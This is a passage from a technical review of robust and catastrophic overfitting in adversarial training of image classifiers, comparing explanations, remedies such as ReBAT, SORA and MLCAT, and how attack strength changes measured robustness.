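Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models at 8/255 on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With the easiest images, robust test accuracy did not decline during training. With random images, the model overfitted as usual. With the hardest images, the model eventually fitted its training set but remained close to useless on attacked test images, even after longer training or with a different optimiser. The hardest subset gave a much better result in ordinary training on clean images.

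They also trained on the whole dataset and tracked the loss on ten groups of images, sorted by difficulty. The loss fell first on the easiest images. Late in training, it fell fastest on the hard groups, while robust test error rose.

These results fit the finding that images whose loss becomes small late in training are mainly responsible for overfitting. They are harder to reconcile with the overfitting that continued after Yu and colleagues removed large-loss images, but that removal happened at epoch 100 and was far less drastic than keeping only the easiest fifth of the dataset from the start. When Liu and colleagues used the easiest 20,000, 30,000 or 40,000 images, the extra data helped only with early stopping, which implies that models trained on these larger subsets still overfitted.

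Their theory begins with a linear classifier trained on one of several kinds of data. Each kind k has a distance rₖ between its classes, and a smaller distance makes it harder. If the classifier trains only on kind l, its robust error on the whole mixture is:

R(rₗ, ε) = Σₖ pₖ Φ(rₖ g(rₗ) − ε)

Here pₖ is the share of kind k, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and g grows with rₗ. Suppose all test data are of one kind and rₖg is 1 after training on hard data and 2 after training on easy data. With ε = 0, the robust errors are 15.9% and 2.3%, a difference of 13.6 points. With ε = 1, they are 50.0% and 15.9%, a difference of 34.1 points.

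In the linear model's formula, this difference grows with the budget up to a point and then falls, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it always grows. At ε = 3, both classifiers fail on most images, with errors of 97.7% and 84.1%, which brings the difference back to 13.6 points.

For nonlinear networks, they proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. A network with a large constant can be more vulnerable to small perturbations. The theorem makes these assumptions:

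- The task has two classes, with labels −1 and +1, and the network's output lies between them.
- The data distribution is a mixture of components. In each one, the output of a smooth function rarely strays far from its average, a property called isoperimetry. The constant c measures how tightly the outputs concentrate.
- The n training points come from component l. Its difficulty is σₗ², the variance of the label that remains once the input is known.
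- The network has b weights, which lie in a region of diameter at most W. Its output changes by at most J times the change in the weights.
- The mean squared error on attacked training points is C.

Let h(C, ε) be the smallest amount by which an attack can move the output in both directions around any training point, among all networks with a training error of at most C. Then define:

γ = σₗ² + h(C, ε)² − C

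If γ is not negative, the Lipschitz constant has a lower bound with high probability. For a network with very many weights and inputs of dimension m, the bound is approximately, up to a constant factor:

Lip(f) ≳ γ √[ nm / (b c log(4WJ/γ)) ]

The bound rises with γ. When σₗ² = 0.2 and h = 0.3, training that lowers C from 0.25 to 0.05 raises γ from 0.04 to 0.24. If a larger budget then raises h to 0.5, γ grows to 0.40. Fitting the training set more closely, using harder data and using a larger budget therefore all raise the bound. At very large budgets, the network may be unable to reach a low C, so γ can stay negative, in which case the theorem gives no bound.

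Calculating the Lipschitz constant of a large network exactly is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues estimated upper bounds for ResNet-18 models trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The values are in tens of thousands:

| Training images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| Random | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 |
| Hardest | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 |

The estimates rise with difficulty and with the budget, which is consistent with the theory. But they are upper bounds and the theorem gives a lower bound, so they can't confirm the theorem directly. The two bounds are also very far apart. For a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights and 10,000 images of 3,072 values each, the formula gives a lower bound of about 3, taking the largest possible γ of 2 and setting the constant factor, c and the logarithm to 1. A network can easily satisfy that bound without being vulnerable,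 so the subset experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

More recent work also suggests that adversarial training can over-learn difficult images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* measures how much perturbing an image changes a network's raw class scores. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, random perturbations changed the scores more on the images that the network then got wrong. In an adversarially trained one, PGD-20 changed the scores less on failures than on successes. The paper concludes that the network has over-learned the failures, but a simpler possibility is that these images lie close to a decision boundary, where a small change is enough to cause an error. The paper uses the finding to explain the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. It doesn't test whether over-learning grows with the budget or causes the best–final gap.

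### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues looked for the cause in the features a network uses. A feature can belong to one class, as antlers do to deer, or to several, as wheels do to cars and trucks. Wheels help to distinguish cars and trucks from birds, but not from each other.

To measure how much a network relies on shared features, they used its last layer, which multiplies each feature g(x)ₖ by a weight W[i, k] and adds the products to obtain the score for class i. The list of products shows how much each feature contributed. Averaging these lists over the attacked test images of class i gives a vector Aᵢ. The similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the class attribution similarity, or CAS, adds up the positive similarities:

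C[i, j] = (Aᵢ · Aⱼ) / (‖Aᵢ‖ ‖Aⱼ‖)

CAS = Σ_{i≠j} max(C[i, j], 0)

Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so CAS can range from 0 to 90. A high value means the network uses many of the same features to recognise different classes.

Early in training, both kinds of feature lower the loss. Later, shared features become a cost, because wheels in a picture of a car also raise the score for trucks, and a one-hot label penalises any probability given to trucks. The network therefore relies more on features that belong to a single class, and loses information that would have helped on new images. At 2/255, Wei and colleagues found no significant difference in CAS between the best and final checkpoints, and the difference grew up to 8/255. For larger budgets they give these values:

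| Training budget | Epoch 10 | Best | Final | Fall from best to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 16.6 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 9.1 |

Wei and colleagues explain the smaller absolute gap above 8/255 by saying that the network learns fewer shared features, so it has fewer to lose.

They also built a toy model with three classes and six features. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. When a feature is present, its value is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and otherwise it is zero. The classifier gives every class-specific feature the weight w₁ and every shared feature the weight w₂. The attacker can change each feature by up to ε, which must be less than μ/2. After substituting the attacker's best move, the average loss is:

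(−μ + 2ε) w₁ + (−μ + 2ε + σ/√π) w₂ + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

The last term is a penalty on large weights. The extra σ/√π appears because two wrong classes compete with the correct one. The stronger of the two benefits from whichever shared feature happens to be larger, and the larger of two independent normal values exceeds their mean by σ/√π on average. Minimising the loss gives:

w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ

w₂ = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ, or zero if this is negative

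The shared features therefore disappear above the threshold ε₀ = ½(μ − σ/√π), while the class-specific ones always keep a positive weight. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the threshold is about 0.36. At ε = 0.1 the weights are 0.80 and 0.52, at 0.3 they are 0.40 and 0.12, and at 0.4 they are 0.20 and 0. (The published proof has a sign error here. Above the threshold, the loss rises with w₂ instead of falling, which is why the best weight is zero.)

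Wei and colleagues also proved that raising w₂ from zero towards w₁ makes the correct class more likely to beat any given wrong class under attack, so training above the threshold discards a useful feature. Softer labels raise the threshold, which links this explanation to the one based on memorised labels.

The toy model shows why a larger budget discourages shared features, but it doesn't reproduce robust overfitting. Its loss is an average over the whole data distribution, so it has no separate training and test sets. It also gives only the final weights, so it can't show robust accuracy peaking and then declining. The threshold is in the units of the toy features, so it can't be converted to a budget such as 8/255.

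The measurements on real networks are only partly consistent with the explanation. At 8/255, CAS falls from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 9.0 at the end of training, but robust accuracy rises from 36.9% to 42.5% over the same period. A network can therefore use fewer shared features and still be more robust. When the budget increases from 8/255 to 12/255, the fall in CAS shrinks by more than a third, while the gap shrinks only from 5.3 to 4.6 points. The final model also loses roughly a tenth of the best robust accuracy at all three budgets, so the shrinking gap may be partly due to lower peak accuracy rather than less forgetting.

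### An imbalance between learner and attacker

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* treats adversarial training as a game between a learner, which changes the weights, and an attacker, which changes the images. At a high learning rate, the two reach a balance, and robust accuracy stays roughly constant. Cutting the rate lets the learner fit fine local details while the attacker stays the same. In the paper's experiments, models overfit whenever the researchers cut the rate, but not when they kept it at 0.1.

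The network uses its new ability to memorise non-robust features, which are patterns that help it classify ordinary images but that an attacker can easily change. Suppose an attack adds faint cat-like patterns to a picture of a dog. By memorising the correct label, the network learns to associate those patterns with dogs. An attacker can later make it mistake a cat for a dog by strengthening the cat-like patterns already in the picture, which is easier than adding dog-like ones.

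The researchers tested this with attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60. Later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a learning rate cut, but most of them correctly after one. The errors also changed as predicted. For example, if the network had often mistaken dogs for cats in training before the cut, it tended to mistake more cats for dogs in testing afterwards.

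Overfitting is worst at intermediate training budgets. At small budgets, the attacker adds few non-robust features, so memorising them does little harm. At very large budgets, the attacker is strong enough to stop the learner from memorising them even after the learning-rate cut.

This explanation suggests two remedies, weakening the learner or strengthening the attacker. To weaken the learner, the researchers divided the learning rate by less than the usual factor of 10. With weight averaging and no other change, the AutoAttack gap was 6.06 points for a factor of 10, 3.43 for a factor of 4 and 0.23 for a factor of 1.5. To strengthen the attacker, they kept the factor of 10 and raised the training budget after the cut. All of these models faced AutoAttack at 8/255:

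| Training budget after the cut | Clean accuracy, best | Robust, best | Robust, final | Best–final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 83.50% | 49.89% | 43.83% | 6.06 points |
| 10/255 | 80.66% | 50.89% | 46.13% | 4.76 points |
| 12/255 | 78.17% | 50.99% | 47.66% | 3.33 points |
| 14/255 | 73.92% | 50.28% | 48.53% | 1.75 points |
| 16/255 | 69.51% | 49.58% | 48.53% | 1.05 points |

Strengthening the attacker narrows the gap and hardly changes the best robust accuracy, but clean accuracy falls by 14 points from the first row to the last.

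The paper's main method, ReBAT, weakens the learner. It combines weight averaging with a small rate cut and penalises differences between the current network's predictions and those of the averaged network. ReBAT++ also raises the training budget to 10/255 after the cut. The robust accuracies are again for AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network and method | Clean accuracy, best | Robust, best | Robust, final | Best–final gap |
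|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, PGD | 81.61% | 47.51% | 42.31% | 5.20 points |
| PreActResNet-18, ReBAT | 81.86% | 51.13% | 51.22% | −0.09 points |
| PreActResNet-18, ReBAT++ | 78.71% | 51.49% | 51.39% | 0.10 points |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 86.38% | 51.94% | 45.87% | 6.07 points |
| Wide ResNet, ReBAT | 85.25% | 54.78% | 54.80% | −0.02 points |
| Wide ResNet, ReBAT++ | 81.65% | 54.80% | 54.91% | −0.11 points |

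ReBAT closes the gap without changing the attack. The stronger attack in ReBAT++ adds at most 0.4 points of robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and lowers clean accuracy by more than 3 points, from 81.86% to 78.71% on the smaller network.

These results show that the size of the learning-rate cut matters a great deal, but other explanations predict that too. ReBAT's robust accuracy on the training images ended at about 65%, compared with more than 80% for PGD training. A network that fits its training images less closely also memorises fewer labels, has a small loss on fewer images and fits fewer hard images. The balance explanation is also difficult to test in advance, because the paper has no separate measure of the learner's and the attacker's strength that would predict a peak near 10/255.

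### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The removal experiments are hard to compare because they define difficulty differently and remove images at different times. A cleaner design would train one network at 8/255 up to the learning rate cut, sort the training images by their loss at that moment, and keep the groups fixed from then on. Several copies of the network could then continue from the same checkpoint, each with one change:

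- **Remove the hardest fifth of the images.** If hard images cause overfitting, the gap should shrink much more than after removing a random fifth.
- **Remove the easiest fifth.** The gap should shrink if images that were already easy are responsible, and change little if the damage comes from images that the network fits late.
- **Keep every image but soften the labels of the hardest fifth.** If unsuitable labels are the problem, this should work about as well as removing those images. If the images do harm through their unusual features, it should work less well.
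- **Keep the one-hot labels but penalise any fall in CAS.** The gap should shrink if losing shared features is a cause, and stay the same if the loss is only a symptom.

The comparison should also control for how closely each network fits its training data, for example by comparing the runs when each reaches 65% robust accuracy on the training images, as well as at the end of training. If PGD training has lost no more test robustness than ReBAT by that point, ReBAT's advantage comes mainly from fitting the training data less closely. If PGD training has already lost more, the advantage also depends on what the network learns.

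Repeating the runs at 4/255, 12/255 and 16/255, with matched test budgets, would test the explanations for why the gap depends on the budget. If labels are the main cause, softening them should help more as the budget grows, as long as the network can still memorise them. If the loss of shared features is the main cause, protecting them only after the cut should help less above 8/255, where the network has learned fewer of them. A stronger attacker could explain the smaller gap at 16/255 only if the network memorises fewer non-robust features after the cut than it does at 8/255. The test with misclassified images from epoch 60 could measure this directly.

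## Single-step training and sudden collapse at larger budgets

Models trained with a single-step attack can lose their robustness much more abruptly than in the gradual decline described so far. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, and its accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 44.36% at epoch 20 to 0% at epoch 21. When they trained the same kind of network with PGD-10, accuracy fell from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200. The best–final gap counts both the catastrophic overfitting in the FGSM run and the robust overfitting in the PGD run as lost robust accuracy, 44.36 and 15.72 points respectively.

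The size of the gap doesn't reliably show whether a model has collapsed. After a complete collapse, the gap equals the best accuracy, which is lower at larger budgets. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a ResNet-18 trained at 16/255 with a single-step method collapsed completely, but its gap under PGD-10 was only 26.01 points. Another single-step method, FGSM-MEP, fell from 28.66% to 13.13%, a gap of 15.53 points, which is almost the same as in the PGD run of Li and colleagues. But the final FGSM-MEP model scored 3.12% under PGD-50 and 0.00% under AutoAttack, so it too had collapsed.

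### Why a single large step fails

FGSM's single step works well if the loss keeps rising along its whole length. *SORA* approximates the loss along the step with a quadratic:

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2) pᵀHp

Here α is the step size, g is the gradient at the starting point x, p is the sign of each entry of g, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If pᵀHp is negative, the loss peaks at α* = ‖g‖₁ / |pᵀHp| and returns to its starting value at 2α*.

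Suppose the loss peaks at 3/255. A step of 4/255 still raises the loss, but a step of 8/255 goes far enough past the peak to lower it below its starting value. The attacked image is then easier to classify than the starting image, and the network never trains on the harder images in between. Researchers call such images abnormal adversarial examples.

The gradient term grows in proportion to the step size, while the curvature term grows with the square of the step size. Curvature that is harmless at 4/255 can therefore make the attack fail at 16/255, which is why larger budgets and larger steps both make collapse more likely. Training can also make the problem worse, because the training loss can fall when the loss surface curves enough for the attack to overshoot.

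### Epsilon overfitting

*SORA* uses the term epsilon overfitting for a network that becomes accurate at particular perturbation sizes and fails at others. The paper attributes it to training with a fixed, fairly large step and little variety in direction. This table compares a collapsed FGSM model with a PGD-trained one, both trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Test budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-10-trained, under FGSM | PGD-10-trained, under PGD |
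|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

The collapsed model's FGSM accuracy rises from 38.17% to 91.33% when the budget grows from 3/255 to 5/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 5/255. A rise this large means the attack is missing adversarial examples. Testing a model with FGSM at several budgets can therefore reveal a collapse without a multi-step attack, although a steady decline in accuracy wouldn't rule one out.

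### Remedies and the budgets at which they work

Most remedies vary the training attack or keep the loss surface close to linear:

- **Random starts** add uniform noise of up to ε to each value before the FGSM step, then clip the total change back to the budget.
- **N-FGSM** uses noise of up to 2ε and doesn't clip the total change to the budget.
- **GradAlign** penalises differences in direction between the gradient at the clean image and at a randomly perturbed copy.
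- **AAER** sorts the attacked images in each batch into normal and abnormal ones. It adds a penalty that grows with the share of abnormal images and with how unusually the network's loss and outputs change on them.

In *SORA*'s experiments, all four methods avoided collapse on CIFAR-10 at a training budget of 8/255. Their robust accuracy under PGD at 9/255 was between 41.89% and 44.64%, compared with 45.94% for PGD-10 training.

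At 16/255, random starts and GradAlign no longer prevented collapse. Zhao and colleagues give these CIFAR-10 results under PGD-10, with both budgets at 16/255:

| Method | Best | Final | Best–final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random starts | 26.01% | 0.00% | 26.01 points |
| GradAlign | 33.12% | 0.00% | 33.12 points |
| ZeroGrad, which ignores the smallest gradient values | 32.67% | 31.77% | 0.90 points |
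| NuAT, which penalises output changes under attack | 35.22% | 34.85% | 0.37 points |
| Random starts with a penalty on outlying weights | 36.82% | 36.21% | 0.61 points |

Random starts and GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs. The GradAlign result depends on the strength of its penalty, so it doesn't show that the method must fail at this budget.

*SORA* compares four other methods across training budgets. MultiGrad changes a value only if the gradients from several random starts agree on the direction, and ATAS gives images with large gradients a smaller step. The accuracies are for PGD-10, apparently at matched test budgets:

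| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.53% | 41.91% | 12.08% | 8.86% |
| MultiGrad | 66.49% | 43.33% | 36.65% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 66.44% | 48.73% | 37.54% | 29.23% |
| SORA | 66.86% | 48.64% | 37.32% | 27.12% |

MultiGrad nearly matches N-FGSM at 12/255 but has no robustness at 16/255, so a method that works at one budget can fail at the next. At 12/255, ATAS's accuracy has a standard deviation of 9.60 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed much further than others.

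SORA adapts the step size to the measured curvature. Let g′ be the gradient after the step. The method estimates the best step as:

α* = 0.02 / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁), but at most 2ε

If the ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is 0.5, α* is 0.04, or about 10/255. If the gradient has reversed and the ratio is −0.5, α* drops to about 3.4/255. SORA then draws a separate step for each input value uniformly between zero and α*. It uses a running average of the ratio from earlier batches, so it needs no extra gradient computations.

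On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, α* stayed at its maximum for almost the whole run, so the random step sizes probably matter more than the curvature estimate. The estimate matters more on PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, where removing it reduced accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. N-FGSM and AAER both scored below 2% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST at 8/255, compared with 35.54% for SORA. The budget at which a remedy fails depends on both the dataset and the method.

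The cosine of the angle between the same two gradients, g and g′, can give an early warning of collapse. This measure, called PertAlign, is close to 1 when the loss is nearly linear. In one FGSM run, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

### The backdoor explanation

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to some of its training images. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Zhao and colleagues propose that a collapsed network develops a similar rule without an attacker. In their account, FGSM perturbations contain a faint pattern for each class, and the network learns to predict the label from that pattern. This would explain why their collapsed random-start model correctly classified 80.80% of clean images and 76.62% of FGSM images, but none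 under PGD-10.

To test the idea, they averaged the perturbation directions within each class and added a loss term that pushes each perturbation away from its class average. With this term, random-start training at 16/255 no longer collapsed. Its robust accuracy was 34.20% at the best checkpoint and 33.99% at the end.

The result fits the backdoor explanation, but the added term also makes the perturbations more varied, which should prevent epsilon overfitting whether or not there are triggers. Their measurements also show that the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, which is harder to reconcile with class-specific triggers. Zhao and colleagues respond that the triggers are only a small part of each perturbation.

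They also found that collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights, and built a penalty for them. If w̄ is the average absolute weight in a layer, the penalty on a weight w is approximately:

exp(|w − w̄|/w̄ − 10) · |w − w̄|

The exponential factor is about 0.0001 when w differs from w̄ by the size of w̄, which makes the penalty negligible, and rises to about 7.4 when the difference is 12 times w̄. This penalty kept training stable in all three runs at 16/255, but large weights could be a consequence of the collapse as well as a cause.

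### The test on training images

The two failures differ most clearly on the training images, which is why Rice and colleagues test those images with a stronger attack, as noted earlier:

| Measurement late in single-step training | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy on training images | High | High, often after a sudden rise |
| Multi-step accuracy on training images | Still rising or steady | Falls to near zero |
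| Multi-step accuracy on test images | Declines gradually | Falls to near zero |

In their own FGSM experiment, they used random starts at a budget of 8/255 and first tried the recommended step size of 10/255, but the model eventually collapsed on their 200-epoch schedule. A step size of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy still fell by 6.1 points, while clean accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.6%. Avoiding catastrophic overfitting therefore doesn't protect a model from robust overfitting, so both need checking.

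### Training attacks that become too weak

Li and colleagues argue that both failures have the same main cause, which they call perturbation underfitting. The training attack becomes too weak for the current network, so the network stops learning from hard examples. They measure this with a strength gap S, the difference in loss between a stronger attack and the training attack on the same network:

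S = L(f(x + δ_strong), y) − L(f(x + δ_train), y)

For the FGSM-trained network, the stronger attack was PGD-10. S was small at first, jumped at epoch 21, when robustness collapsed, and stayed large. From epoch 21, the FGSM perturbations did no more damage to a separate network trained with PGD-10 than random noise did. When training adjusted the attack's starting point and step size to raise the loss, both the collapse and the growth in S were much smaller.

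This is strong evidence about catastrophic overfitting but weaker evidence about robust overfitting. For a network trained with PGD-5, S measured against PGD-20 grew steadily during training. The paper shows S only as curves and has no measurements of it for PGD-10 training, the usual setting for robust overfitting. Like the robust loss, S can grow without many predictions changing.

If weak attacks were the main cause of robust overfitting, a stronger attack should reveal a loss of robustness on the training images too. Rice and colleagues' diagnostic relies on the opposite observation, that robustness on the training images improves. ReBAT and training on half a million generated images also closed the gap between best and final robust accuracy without a stronger attack.

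Attack strength still has some influence. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, raising the training budget after the learning rate cut narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues also built APART, a training method that strengthens its perturbations as training proceeds. It reached 49.30% under PGD-20, compared with 47.43% for PGD-10 training, and took 29 seconds per epoch instead of 133. However, APART also perturbs the signals inside the network, which could reduce overfitting in other ways. Weak training attacks are thus a good explanation for sudden collapse but at most a partial one for gradual decline.

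### Reporting the two failures separately

Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a collapse. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty fast training methods and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. Plain FGSM training scored 42.99% under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points over three runs. The selected checkpoints probably came from before any collapse, so this small spread doesn't mean training was stable to the end.

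A large spread between runs can be a sign that some of them collapsed. In the same benchmark, ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. Under PGD-10 the standard deviation was only 3.46 points, so an evaluation using only a quick attack could easily have missed the failure.

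In a budget sweep with single-step training, each run therefore needs these checks and records:

1. After every epoch, attack the same sample of training images with the single-step training attack and with a multi-step attack at the same budget.
2. Mark the run as collapsed if multi-step accuracy on these images falls to near zero while single-step accuracy stays high. Confirm the result for the final checkpoint with AutoAttack, since PGD-10 can miss a collapse.
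3. At each budget, report how many runs collapsed and at which epochs. Average the best–final gap only over the other runs, and print the number of collapsed runs beside it.
4. For a collapsed run whose best checkpoint came before the collapse, split the gap at the last checkpoint before the collapse, θ_pre:

G = [R(θ_best) − R(θ_pre)] + [R(θ_pre) − R(θ_final)]

The first bracket is the gradual loss and the second is the collapse. If robust accuracy peaks at 46%, declines to 42% and then drops to zero, the 46-point gap consists of 4 points of gradual loss and 42 points of collapse.

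Averaging all the runs would hide this difference. Suppose three runs at 16/255 have gaps of 30, 2 and 1 points, and only the first collapsed. The average gap of 11 points is not close to any of them. It would be clearer to report that one of the three runs collapsed and that the other two had an average gap of 1.5 points.

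## Stronger attacks within the same budget

Multi-step attacks such as PGD can also miss adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy they give is only an upper bound on the true value, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. A better search over the same perturbations lowers this bound, and may lower it by different amounts for the best and final checkpoints. The gap measured under PGD can therefore be larger or smaller than the true gap, and a small one needs checking with stronger attacks.

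### The same two checkpoints under four attacks

Dong and colleagues ran four attacks on the best and final checkpoints of one PGD-trained ResNet-18. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) in the table replaces the cross-entropy loss with the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The last two columns show how much lower each accuracy is than under PGD-10.

| Attack | Best | Final | Best–final gap | Drop from PGD-10, best | Drop from PGD-10, final |
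|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 52.64% | 44.92% | 7.72 points | – | – |
| PGD-1000 | 51.22% | 42.74% | 8.48 points | 1.42 points | 2.18 points |
| C&W, 1,000 steps | 50.11% | 43.63% | 6.48 points | 2.53 points | 1.29 points |
| AutoAttack | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 points | 4.90 points | 3.08 points |

The weights are the same in every row, but the gap ranges from 5.90 to 8.48 points. Write E(θ) for the drop in a model's robust accuracy when attack B replaces attack A. The two gaps are then related by:

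G_B = G_A − E(θ_best) + E(θ_final)

A stronger attack lowers both the best and final robust accuracy, but it can widen or narrow the gap between them. PGD-1000 widens the gap because its longer search lowers the final model's accuracy more than the best model's, while AutoAttack narrows the gap because it lowers the best model's accuracy more.

For these two checkpoints, the loss of robustness is large under every attack, so the choice of attack changes only the measured size of the loss, although in other cases it changes the conclusion.

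### A floor under the training loss

The clearest example is MLCAT, which Yu and colleagues based on their finding that small-loss images drive robust overfitting. The method sets a floor ℓ_min for the loss. In each batch, the network trains as usual on images whose loss is above the floor, and the method raises the loss on the rest. MLCAT has two versions.

Loss scaling multiplies each small loss ℓ by ℓ_min/ℓ, which raises it to ℓ_min. The training program has to treat this factor as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise the scaled loss would always equal ℓ_min and the network would learn nothing from the image. In effect, the network trains on small-loss images with a higher learning rate.

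If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, and a floor of 1.5 makes the scaling factor about 150. Without scaling, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. Scaling raises it to about 1.5, which is more than the maximum of 1 that it can reach without scaling when the network gets an image completely wrong. According to Yu and colleagues, these large updates keep the network from fitting the easy images closely.

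Weight perturbation leaves the factor at 1 and changes the weights at which the network computes the loss. Let g be the gradient, with respect to the weights θ, of the total loss on the small-loss images. The method computes:

v = γ (‖θ‖ / ‖g‖) g

It then trains on those images with the loss L(f(x + δ; θ + v), y), where v is the weight perturbation and γ sets its size. Moving the weights along g raises the total loss on the small-loss images, although some may stay below the floor. Ordinary adversarial weight perturbation uses the loss on all the images instead.

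These are the results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | PGD-20 gap | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | AutoAttack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 7.86 points | 47.99% | 42.08% | 5.91 points |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 0.03 points | 28.12% | 26.93% | 1.19 points |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 0.83 points | 50.70% | 50.32% | 0.38 points |

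The accuracy of loss scaling halves when the attack changes from PGD-20 to AutoAttack. Under PGD-20, it seems to solve overfitting completely, with a gap of 0.03 points and a higher peak than PGD training. Under AutoAttack, even its best checkpoint is about 14 points less robust than the final, overfitted checkpoint of PGD training.

The AutoAttack gap doesn't reveal this failure. At 1.19 points, it is still much smaller than the 5.91 points for PGD training. If a paper ran AutoAttack on both checkpoints but reported only the differences, loss scaling would rank far above the baseline.

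The failure is larger still for a Wide ResNet on SVHN. The best loss-scaled checkpoint appears 23 points more robust than the PGD-trained one under PGD-20 (78.96% versus 55.72%), but it is 13 points less robust under AutoAttack (34.66% versus 48.00%). On CIFAR-100, PGD-20 alone reveals the weakness. A loss-scaled PreActResNet-18 peaks at 20.09%, compared with 28.01% for PGD training, although the gap between its best and final robust accuracy is only 1.95 points.

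Weight perturbation does well under both attacks. Yu and colleagues tested it on three datasets with two networks and two norms, and its best AutoAttack accuracy was higher than that of PGD training in all twelve combinations. Its gap between best and final AutoAttack accuracy never exceeded 0.38 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but reached 2.14 points on SVHN.

PGD-20 still overstates the improvement. The final weight-perturbed model in the table beats early-stopped PGD training by 5.36 points under PGD-20 but by only 2.33 under AutoAttack. Its lead over ordinary adversarial weight perturbation at the best checkpoint also shrinks, from 2.94 points under PGD-20 to 0.76 under AutoAttack.

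Yu and colleagues say the weakness of loss scaling doesn't matter, because they designed that version only to verify the cause of robust overfitting. But its small gap is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that never became very robust had less robustness to lose. The results for weight perturbation support their explanation better.

### Why rescaled losses can mislead PGD

PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Let z_k be the network's logit for class k, the raw score that the softmax function turns into the probability p_k. The gradient with respect to the image is then:

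∇ₓL = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y)

Each term points towards one wrong class, and its weight is the probability of that class. The gradient is a poor guide in two situations:

- **The logits are very far apart.** Every wrong class then has a probability close to zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero.
- **The logits are very close together.** The wrong classes then have similar probabilities, so the gradient averages over all of them instead of pointing towards the one that is easiest to reach.

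Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, its strongest rival 0.9, and the other eight classes 0. The image is nearly misclassified as the rival, but the rival gets only 24% of the weight in the gradient. If the attacker multiplies all the logits by 10 before applying the softmax, the rival's share rises to 99.9%. This changes the direction of the search without changing any prediction, because the order of the logits stays the same.

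*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) used this logit-scaling attack on GAIRAT, a training method that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT judges how near an image is by how few PGD steps it takes to get it misclassified. On CIFAR-10, the GAIRAT paper had reported 53.76% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. With the logits multiplied by 10, GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.89%.

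The same multiplication weakened the attack on ordinary adversarial training, whose accuracy rose to 52.61%. No single factor gives the strongest attack on every model, so a fair comparison takes each model's lowest accuracy over many factors. Measured this way, GAIRAT was about 3 points less robust than ordinary adversarial training instead of 7 points more robust. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 small PGD steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack alone would not have revealed its weakness.

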